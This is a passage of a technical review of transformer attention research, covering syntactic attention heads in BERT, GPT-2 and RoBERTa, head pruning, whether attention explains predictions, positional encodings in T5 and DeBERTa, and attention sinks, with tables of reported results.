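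| Relation | Example | Layer and head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* and *bank* | 8, 11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | *raised* and *rates* | 8, 10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | *were* and *raised* | 4, 10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | *its* and *rates* | 7, 6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | *at* and *banks* | 9, 6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
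| Noun modifying a noun | *interest* and *rates* | 4, 10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | *bank* and *raised* | 8, 2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 7, 6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The heads for determiners and direct objects predict the linked word far better than any fixed offset, but the best head for noun modifiers does no better than an offset. Layer 4, head 10 is the best head for noun modifiers, adjectives and both kinds of auxiliary. The linked word usually comes next in all four relations, so this head may mostly attend to the next word. But it can't be purely positional, since it beats the fixed offset by 42 points on passive auxiliaries.

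Layer 5, head 4 also does well at coreference. When a phrase refers back to something, this head attends most to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. By comparison, choosing the nearest mention is right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word is right 52% of the time, and a simple rule-based system is right 69% of the time.

Together, BERT's attention heads capture much more of a sentence's syntax than any single head does. Clark and colleagues trained a small parser that adds up the heads' attention, with a weight for each head. It found the right parent for 61% of words, and 77% when the weights could also depend on which two words it was comparing. The same parser scored only 30% with a BERT whose weights above the embeddings were random. A network that used the words and the distance between them, but no attention, scored 58%, so about 19 of the 77 points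 seem to depend on BERT's attention.

### How many heads could be specialized

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention patterns by their shape. They distinguished five types:

- vertical: most tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, usually special ones
- diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it
- vertical and diagonal combined
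- block: tokens attend within their own sentence when the input has two
- heterogeneous: everything else

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention patterns by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and applied it to versions of BERT-base fine-tuned on seven tasks. Between 32% and 61% of the patterns were heterogeneous, depending on the task. They treat this percentage as an upper bound on the share of heads that could encode linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

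The bound may be too low. In BERT's direct-object head, objects attend to their verbs, but Clark and colleagues found that words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token. On a typical sentence, this head's pattern would be a vertical stripe with one or two exceptions, which the classifier might well label vertical.

Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that link a word to its semantic roles, such as *he* and *agitated* in *He was becoming agitated*. They used 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. Two of the 144 heads gave these links noticeably more weight than the others did, averaging 0.20 and 0.21. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence of specialization, and disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

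### GPT-2 and RoBERTa

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) studied the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. It excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which averaged 57% of the total, and measured how much of the rest connected words in a dependency relation. The share was highest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0.

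This measure is hard to interpret because it favours short distances. The highest-scoring head (layer 4, head 11) simply attends to the previous token. It scores 0.42 because two adjacent tokens have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation. Across all heads, the score fell as average attention distance rose (r = −0.73). Comparing such a head with Clark and colleagues' fixed-offset baseline would have shown that it is positional.

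The better evidence that GPT-2's heads specialize comes from the content of the tokens they attend to. One head directs 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21%. The five heads that attend most to determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three. Vig and Belinkov also found the sentences that produced each head's largest attention weights. In one head, the comma in *Amman, Jordan* attends to the end of *Amman*, which helps the model predict *Jordan*. Another attends from a half-written acronym to the words it stands for. A third concentrates on words in repeated phrases and resembles what later researchers call an induction head.

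These examples fit GPT-2's training to predict the next token. GPT-2's masking also rules out some of the heads found in BERT, because it prevents tokens from attending forward. BERT's determiner head links *the* forward to its noun, and its preposition head links *at* forward to *banks*. In GPT-2, only a head that attends back from the noun could make these links, and a search for heads that attend in the same direction as BERT's would miss it.

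Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, used the same largest-weight method to compare BERT-large and RoBERTa-large (384 heads each), ignoring the direction of each link. The table gives the accuracy of the best head, with an untrained BERT-large as a further baseline.

| Relation | BERT, lower case | BERT, with capitals | RoBERTa | Fixed offset | Untrained BERT |
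|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Object | 86.4 | 77.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 93.2 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 82.7 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The best of 384 heads in an untrained model finds only 11 to 17% of these links, so the trained model's matches are unlikely to result just from picking the best of hundreds of heads.

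RoBERTa scores below BERT on all five relations. Capital letters may explain part of the gap, because RoBERTa's vocabulary is cased and BERT scores nine points lower on objects when its vocabulary is cased too. The ranking also depends on the method. Htut and colleagues built a full tree for each sentence by choosing the links with the largest total attention weight, and RoBERTa did better than BERT on the four relations they compared. Although the procedure started from the correct root, the best heads in both models produced trees little better than those from a rule that links each word to its neighbour. BERT and RoBERTa thus have heads that track single relations, but apparently none that parses whole sentences.

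Fine-tuning changed little. The largest effect was on clauses that serve as subjects, where accuracy rose from 48.1% to 63.0% after fine-tuning on MNLI. All the scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably has only 27 examples of it, and the rise would be four more correct answers.

### Removing heads

Finding a specialized head doesn't show that removing it would hurt the model's accuracy. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested this on BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI by setting the output of one head at a time to zero. Most removals hardly affected accuracy, and some improved it. They then reduced one layer at a time to its best head. The largest loss was 0.96 points, which was not statistically significant.

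Removing heads from all layers at once requires a ranking. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and measured how strongly the model's loss L reacts to a small change in the switch:

importance of head h = average of |∂L / ∂ξₕ|

Removing up to about 40% of the heads, starting with the least important, caused no noticeable loss in accuracy, but removing more made it drop sharply. This is compatible with the earlier result that almost any single head is dispensable. If two heads supply the same information, accuracy suffers only when both are removed.

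The same paper tested a translation model with an encoder and a decoder, which is the closest evidence for T5. About 20% of the model's heads could be removed without much loss. Cross-attention was by far the most sensitive to removing heads. Cutting the last cross-attention layer to one head lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 13.6 points from 36.05. The same cut in any one of the encoder's self-attention layers lowered it by at most 1.3 points. Michel and colleagues did not test T5, GPT-2 or RoBERTa.

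Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by making them attend equally to all tokens. This is milder than zeroing a head's output, because the head still passes on an average. Disabling single heads improved results by up to 1.2 points, and disabling the whole first layer improved RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 3.2 points. RTE's validation set has fewer than 300 examples, so the 3.2-point gain amounts to about nine of them. However, the models for RTE and for judging sentence similarity relied on the same two heads, which attend to words that occur in both sentences.

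These tests all measure performance on a fine-tuned task. A head that links objects to verbs might be useless for judging sentence pairs and still help BERT predict a masked object.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

A model might classify a film review as positive and give its largest attention weight to *brilliant*. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued from two premises that such a weight does not show that the word caused the classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

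One premise is that a valid explanation should agree with other measures of importance. Two common measures are the gradient, which is how strongly the output changes with a small change in a word's vector, and the effect of leaving the word out. Jain and Wallace found that these two agree well with each other but only weakly with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this evidence convincing.

The other premise is exclusivity: if very different weights would give the same prediction, the original weights can't explain it. Jain and Wallace took trained models, replaced the weights for one text at a time, and easily found alternatives that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter make several objections:

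- A model computes its weights with a component that it trained together with everything else. Replacing them by hand for each text doesn't show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.
- An explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. A film review in their data has 179 tokens on average, and the model reduces them to a single number, so many different weightings will inevitably give the same result.
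- Some tasks don't need attention. With equal weights for all words, the F1 score on one set of news articles only falls from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights on such a task can't tell us much.

They also tested whether alternative weights work as well as the originals. They trained a full model to make nearly the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, then used those weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. But on a task of diagnosing types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931), so the exclusivity objection still applies there.

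Both papers draw their conclusions from recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. The case for using attention as an explanation is weaker in BERT, because it has 144 heads and, from the second layer on, each vector already mixes information from several tokens. A large weight on the position of *brilliant* in layer 9 may therefore reflect information from other words.

Clark and colleagues respond that they study attention to learn what BERT has learned, not to explain its predictions. That answer is reasonable for their claims about syntax, but there are better measures for explaining predictions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words and observed how soon the decision changed. Attention multiplied by its gradient identified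 the important words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other measures are designed to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention weights to pick out the sentences that matter in a legal case, but checks the choice by removing those sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes.

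### Three ways to add position

Many heads attend to tokens based on their position, and the model families differ most in how they supply position information. Without this information, shuffling an encoder's input tokens would only reorder its output vectors.

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 learn one vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding. If w is a token's embedding and p its position vector, the score between tokens i and j in the first layer has four parts:

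qᵢ · kⱼ = (wᵢ + pᵢ)W_Q · (wⱼ + pⱼ)W_K
= wᵢW_Q · wⱼW_K + wᵢW_Q · pⱼW_K + pᵢW_Q · wⱼW_K + pᵢW_Q · pⱼW_K

The parts compare word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. This leaves out normalization and the vector BERT adds to mark which of two sentences a token belongs to. In later layers, words and positions have mixed in the hidden state, so this split no longer works.

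T5 adds nothing to the embeddings. Each head has a set of learned numbers, and one of them is added to the score according to the distance between the two tokens:

score = qᵢ · kⱼ + b(j − i)

There are 32 of these numbers per head, so distances have to share them. *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) gives the exact rule. The encoder has 16 groups of distances, called buckets, in each direction. Distances from 0 to 7 have a bucket each, and a longer distance n goes into bucket

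8 + ⌊8 · log(n / 8) / log(128 / 8)⌋

up to a maximum of 15. Distances of 8 to 11 therefore share one number, as do 46 to 63, and everything from 91 tokens on shares the last. Raffel and colleagues used the same numbers in every layer. Descriptions differ on whether T5 divides the dot product by √d: *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) includes the division, while *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) leaves it out, as does T5's released code. Cross-attention gets no such number, since, as *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech* (2024) points out, there is no relative distance between an input token and an output token.

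DeBERTa also uses relative distance, but represents it with vectors, which it keeps apart from the content of the tokens:

score = (qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · r + kⱼ · s) / √(3d)

Here q and k come from content alone, and r and s are learned vectors that depend only on the distance and direction between the tokens. The first term is content-to-content. The second, content-to-position, lets a token attend more to certain distances. A verb, for example, might attend to the token immediately to its left. The third, position-to-content, lets a token receive more attention from certain distances. DeBERTa has no position-to-position term because He and colleagues expected it to add little. The sum is divided by √(3d) instead of √d because it has three terms, each with a variance of about d.

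To illustrate the difference, suppose one head reading *The bank raised its rates* computes the score between *raised* as the query and *bank* as the key. To keep the arithmetic simple, all vectors have two components, the matrices leave them unchanged, and we stop before the division.

- Content: *raised* is (2, 0), *bank* is (1, 1) and *it* is (1, 0).
- BERT and GPT-2: the vectors for positions 2, 3 and 4 are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0).
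- T5: the number for "one place to the left" is 1.5.
- DeBERTa: for the same distance, r is (0.5, 0) and s is (0, 1).

| Scheme | *bank* second, *raised* third | Both one place later | *it* instead of *bank* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GPT-2 | 2 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| T5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| DeBERTa | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |

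Adding *Yesterday* to the start of the sentence moves both words one place to the right. This changes the score in BERT and GPT-2 but not in T5 or DeBERTa. BERT can learn position vectors that make such changes small, but its design does not guarantee this. Replacing *bank* with *it* leaves T5's position term at 1.5, because that term does not depend on which words are involved, while DeBERTa's two position terms fall from 2 to 1.

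The schemes also affect what a probe can find. In BERT and GPT-2, position is part of the hidden state from the start. In T5 and most of DeBERTa, position only influences the attention weights, so it can reach the hidden states only through what the tokens attend to.

Pengcheng He and colleagues trained smaller versions of DeBERTa on the same text to test the effect of removing each part. On RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams, the full model scored 71.7%. Removing either position term lowered this to between 69.3% and 69.6%, and removing the absolute positions that DeBERTa adds near its output lowered it to 70.3%. A RoBERTa trained on the same text scored 66.8%. On MNLI, removing any one of these parts lowered the score by no more than about half a point.

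### What the position vectors contain

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, trained a linear regression to recover positions from the position vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They also trained a classifier to tell which of two positions comes first.

| Model | Average error over 512 positions | Wrong order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72 |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23 |
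| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56 |

Wang and Chen conclude that the encoders don't learn absolute positions and only capture which positions are near each other. They attribute this to the training objective, since a model that sees both sides of a gap can often fill it from the nearest words, whereas GPT-2 needs more precise positions. "Don't learn" is too strong, because the encoders do better than always guessing the middle position, which would give an average error of 128. The regression is also fragile because each run has 768 inputs and only about 410 positions to learn from.

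RoBERTa has the same objective as BERT but less than a fifth of its error, so training must matter as well as the objective. BERT's position vectors change abruptly at position 128, because BERT trained mostly on texts of that length before moving to 512 tokens. Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with BERT's smaller batches, and its vectors resembled BERT's except that they lacked this break. They suspect that large batches produce clearer positions.

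In another experiment, Wang and Chen trained new models that started with the position vectors from BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, and multiplied every position number by four, so that neighbouring words got the vectors for positions 4, 8, 12 and so on. On the larger of two datasets, perplexity (roughly, how many words the model is still choosing between) rose from 12.5 to 323 with BERT's vectors and from 12.6 to 14.4 with RoBERTa's, and stayed at about 26 with GPT-2's. Wang and Chen take this as evidence that BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors encode local position. But they tested GPT-2's vectors only in a causal model, which may not need position vectors at all.

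### Causal models without position vectors

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained with and without positional encodings. The causal models had up to 1.3 billion parameters and an architecture like GPT-3's, and the masked model was based on RoBERTa-large. Both kinds of model were trained on text from the same collection. The table gives their perplexities.

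| Position information | Causal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors, as in BERT and GPT-2 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed penalty that grows with distance | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The causal model performs almost as well without position vectors, but the masked model fails. Without them, the masked model has to make the same prediction for both masks in *a new (mask) opened beside the new (mask)*, because the masks have the same embedding and attend to the same set of tokens.

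In a causal model, the mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens have more to attend to. Haviv and colleagues suggest that the model can estimate how many tokens are available. Suppose a head attends equally to every available token and the first token has a recognizable vector. That vector's share of the output is then 1/2 at position 2 and 1/10 at position 10. The shares at positions 500 and 501 are almost the same, which would fit the team's finding that a probe recovers positions less precisely later in the text. In the model without position vectors, the probe found no position information in the first layer, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors.

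Positional information in causal transformers seems to come from the architecture as much as from training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a probe can recover positions even from an untrained causal transformer with random input vectors, and that the probe does better when the model has more layers. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, based on the similarity of nearby embeddings.

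Trained models also depend on word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a prediction, the average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, roughly what random guessing from the 50,000-token vocabulary would give. But shuffled text is unlike anything in training, so the model may rely less on exact positions than the increase suggests.

GPT-2 gets position information from both its position vectors and its causal mask, while BERT gets it only from its position vectors. GPT-2's insensitivity in Wang and Chen's experiment may therefore come from the mask rather than from better vectors. Running the same test on a causal model with BERT's vectors would help separate the two explanations.

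### Attention patterns in DeBERTa and T5

The main evidence on DeBERTa's attention is in the appendix of the paper that introduced it, where Pengcheng He and colleagues plotted the last layer's attention in RoBERTa and DeBERTa for a few sentences. RoBERTa's patterns have a clear diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves, and vertical stripes at punctuation and frequent words such as *a* and *the*. DeBERTa's patterns have hardly any diagonal and only one stripe, at the classification token at the start.

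He and colleagues attribute the missing diagonal to the way DeBERTa adds absolute positions near the output, and the diagonal is more visible in a version without this step. The stripes are obvious in all three reduced versions of DeBERTa, which each lack either the absolute positions or one of the two position terms, so no single component accounts for their absence from the full model. The evidence is a few plotted examples from one layer, chosen by the model's makers, with no counts over a larger set of texts. Nobody seems to have tested DeBERTa's heads relation by relation, as Clark and colleagues did for BERT.

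T5's learned position biases show which distances each head prefers, so there is no need to run the model on text. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) plots them for one T5 encoder. One head favours nearby tokens, while another suppresses them and leaves distant tokens available. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) found several heads with a strong preference for one exact distance in a T5 model trained on SCAN, an artificial language of navigation commands. *Exploring Pose-based Sign Language Translation* (2025) averaged a T5 model's encoder attention over all layers and found a distinct pattern for each of its 12 heads. The input was body poses rather than text. Some of this regularity would follow from T5's design, because heads with the same number share their distance preferences across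 layers.

Research on T5's cross-attention has mostly had practical aims. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) fine-tuned small versions of T5 and BART, another encoder-decoder, to turn structured data into sentences, and found very similar cross-attention in both despite their different pretraining. The similarity may come from fine-tuning on the same task. According to the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), one of these patterns appears in the decoder's first layer when the model mentions an input item word for word. The pattern is strong enough to help detect items missing from the output.

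## Attention sinks at separators and first tokens

In many BERT and GPT-2 attention patterns, nearly all tokens attend to the same token, which appears as a vertical stripe. In GPT-2 this token is usually the first in the text, and in BERT it is often the separator, [SEP]. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, credit the term to Xiao and colleagues, who introduced it for large decoders in 2023. Earlier papers called the same pattern a "no-op" in BERT and "null attention" in GPT-2.

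*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), counts a token as a sink only if it receives a large attention weight and contributes little relative to the attention it receives. In *The bank raised its rates*, for example, attention from *its* to *bank* reflects who owns the rates. But if *raised*, *its* and *rates* all attend to [SEP], and would do so in almost any other sentence, we learn little about this sentence from those weights.

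### BERT's attention to the separator

Clark and colleagues measured BERT-base's attention on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long and each with two separator tokens, [SEP]. The two separators together would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, but they get more than half in layers 6 to 10. Heads in the early layers often attend to the classification token, [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the last layers to full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues note that [CLS] and [SEP] are in every input and that training never masks them, while full stops and commas are among the most common tokens.

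Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to [SEP] when the head's function doesn't apply. This fits BERT's direct-object head, in which words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another explanation is that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use. In that case, [SEP] should attend to the whole passage, but over 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other separator.

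"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) computes the gradient of BERT's masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight. Heads start to attend heavily to [SEP] at about layer 5, and from there on its gradients are close to zero. Giving [SEP] slightly more or less weight would therefore hardly change BERT's predictions.

However, this test shows only that the separator's own vector adds little, not that BERT could do without the sink. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight alone, but the weights add up to one, so any weight taken from [SEP] has to go to other tokens, which do affect the output.

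### Attention weight times vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain how a token can get most of the attention and add so little. A head's output for token i is a weighted sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. If f(xⱼ) is short, token j adds little to the sum even when its weight is large. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, α‖f(x)‖, and call this norm-based analysis.

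In an invented example, a head computes its output for *raised*:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| *bank* | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| *rates* | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

[SEP] gets 80% of the attention but contributes the least. With the same weight of 0.80, *bank* would contribute 1.60. A head that attends mostly to [SEP] therefore adds almost nothing to the output.

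Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT-base on the same Wikipedia data as Clark and colleagues and found that special tokens and punctuation get large attention weights but generally contribute little. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector f(x) is −0.69, so the more attention [SEP] gets, the shorter its vector tends to be. The correlation is −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

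BERT also seems to use vector length to reduce the influence of common words. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75). A word's attention weight has almost no relationship with its frequency (0.06), so attention weights alone don't show this effect.

Vector length is still an imperfect measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a short one can matter if it points in a direction that no other vector uses. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a constructed two-layer model in which the tokens after [SEP] attend only to [SEP], which adds the same tag to each of them. The second layer then uses the tag to select which tokens to average. This shows that a sink can carry information in principle, but it is weak evidence about BERT, because the model's tag is very large and BERT's separator vectors are short.

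### How GPT-2 produces its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to particular weights. Their account starts from a detail that the attention formula usually leaves out. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and every key:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q + b_Q
kⱼ = xⱼW_K + b_K

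Leaving out normalization and the division by √d, the score that token i gives to token j then has four terms:

qᵢkⱼᵀ = xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ + xᵢW_Qb_Kᵀ + b_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ + b_Qb_Kᵀ

The second and fourth terms don't depend on j, so they add the same amount to all of token i's scores, and the softmax cancels them out. The first term compares the two tokens. The third, b_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ, depends only on the token that receives the attention, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. If this term is much larger for one token than for the rest, the attention pattern has a vertical stripe.

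In most heads of GPT-2's deeper layers, this term is far larger at position 1 than anywhere else. If it added 4 to the first token's score and all scores were otherwise equal, the last token in a 40-token text would give the first token a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 39), or about 0.58. Without the extra 4, the weight would be 0.025.

The term is so large because of what the first feed-forward layer does to the first token's position vector, p₁. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the result the effective positional encoding:

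EPE₁ = p₁ + feed-forward₁(p₁)

Most of the 768 coordinates of the first token's hidden state are close to zero, but three of them (138, 378 and 447) are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Extreme values like these, which occur in a few coordinates at certain tokens, are called massive activations. The vector b_QW_Kᵀ, which multiplies the hidden state in the third term, is also unusually large in those three coordinates. For example, if b_QW_Kᵀ were (0.1, 2, −0.1), the third term would be 39.95 for a first token with hidden state (0.5, 20, 1), but only 1.95 for another token with hidden state (0.5, 1, 1).

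EPE₁ is a simplification because it ignores normalization and attention in the first layer. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared it with the change that p₁ actually causes. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 for the feed-forward step alone and had a median of 0.76 for the whole first layer.

They then intervened on the model as it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each (film reviews, maths problems and computer code). They measured the attention from the second half of each text to position 1, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

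| Intervention | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero, keeping its position vector | 0.561 |
| Swap the directions of EPE₁ and EPE₂ in the first feed-forward output | 0.035 |
| Do the same with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
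| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

If these tokens attended equally to everything available to them, position 1 would get about 0.034. Replacing its position vector or swapping the transformed encodings therefore removes the sink completely. Which token comes first makes no difference. The two swaps are the most informative comparison because they change the same output in the same way, but only the transformed encoding matters. Skipping all feed-forward layers is less informative because it disrupts much else.

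Without the query bias, position 1 still gets over seven times an equal share of attention, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that components outside the circuit also contribute to the sink. They studied one small trained model, and they don't claim to explain why training produces a sink.

Many decoders without a query bias have attention sinks, and researchers have also found sinks in models without feed-forward layers and in models without position encodings. Different architectures must therefore produce sinks in different ways.

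### Why models learn sinks

Attention sinks have three main explanations, and most of the recent evidence comes from decoders. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style decoder, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table is a standard measure of how many heads attend strongly to the sink.

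| Change | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Gate on each output channel, depending on the current hidden state | 4.5 | 202 | 10.0 |
| Fixed gate on each channel | 42.2 | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each attention or feed-forward step | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Squashing each coordinate separately instead of normalizing | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |
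| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only from positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2 | 7,193 | 10.6 |

A head's softmax attention weights add up to one even when no token is relevant, so the weight must go somewhere harmless. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's decoder Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token has the shortest value vector, so the head adds little by default, much like BERT's direct-object head.

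The gates are the strongest evidence for this explanation. A gate that depends on the hidden state gives the model another way to switch off a head's output, and it nearly eliminates the sinks without worsening perplexity, whereas they remain with a fixed gate, which can't respond to the text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that certain computations require a sink, but this can't show that trained models have sinks for that reason.

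Gating doesn't always reduce attention sinks much. In a small pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate reduced attention to the sink by only 17%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

This explanation also leaves open which token becomes the sink. In decoders, the causal mask probably determines this, because the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the sink still formed on the first token in two-layer networks that had a causal mask but no position encodings and were trained on data in which position carried no information.

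Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and with enough layers or a long enough text, the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks slow this over-mixing. They derive an upper limit on how much a change in one token can affect another. The limit depends on the products of attention weights along the paths between the two tokens. If every layer gives 80% of its attention to the sink, a path that avoids the sink for three successive layers has a weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.008.

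One test on Gemma 7B changed a single word in the input, for example from *greatest* to *best*. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token. But Gemma's input normally includes a start token, so some of this effect may come from the unfamiliar input.

Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report support for both predictions. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, about 80% of heads form strong sinks. Sun and colleagues' results fit the prediction about text length poorly. When training included short contexts, raising the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left the sink ratio at 46%. When only long contexts counted towards the loss, the ratio fell sharply. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by drawing attention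 away from distant ones.

The gated model shows that a decoder of this size can work well with hardly any sinks. This doesn't refute the over-mixing account, since a gate that switches heads off would also reduce mixing. The first two explanations are compatible, and over-mixing may be one reason switching heads off is useful.

**Sinks are a by-product of massive activations.** The two usually occur at the same tokens, and Sun and colleagues show how one can lead to the other. In Llama and Qwen decoders, one or two early steps, mostly feed-forward layers, write huge values into a few coordinates of the first token. Normalization then divides the vector by its length:

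normalized h = √d · h / ‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates

Two invented vectors, (1000, 3, −2, 1) and (1000, −5, 4, 2), become about (2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.010, 0.008, 0.004) after normalization. The differences between them almost disappear, so they produce nearly the same key in every text, and heads can easily learn queries that match it.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that sink tokens in Llama 2 have hidden states with much larger norms than those of other tokens, but keys and values with much smaller norms. The small values explain how a token with a huge hidden state can contribute so little. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the sink's value vector also varies much less than those of other tokens.

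In GPT-2, zeroing the key weights for the three extreme coordinates weakened the sink by about a third, so massive activations contribute to the sink in that model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that a gate in Pythia-410M, another decoder, reduced both the sink and the massive activations. The largest activation in any layer fell from 643 to 157.

Massive activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks. In Sun and colleagues' models, extra normalization reduced the largest activation by 86% and left the sink ratio almost unchanged, while training on long contexts made activations ten times as large and produced far fewer sinks. The gate in the pilot experiment halved the largest activations but hardly changed the sink. Massive activations therefore seem to be one way to form a sink, and models must form sinks for some other reason.

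BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa normalize the running sum after every addition. In language models with this design, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found massive activations in the vectors before normalization but not in the hidden states. A search limited to an encoder's hidden states may therefore miss them. Encoders can also have outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that are unusually large across most tokens.

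### Sinks in each family

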